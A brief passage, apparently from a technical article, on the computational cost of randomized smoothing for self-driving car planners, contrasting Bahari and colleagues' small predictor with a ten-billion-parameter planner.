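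It also applies only to the smoothed planner, so the car would have to run the planner on all the noisy copies in every planning cycle. Bahari and colleagues needed less than 0.1 seconds for 100 copies with their small predictor. Running a planner with ten billion parameters a hundred times per cycle, with several cycles a second, would take far more computation.
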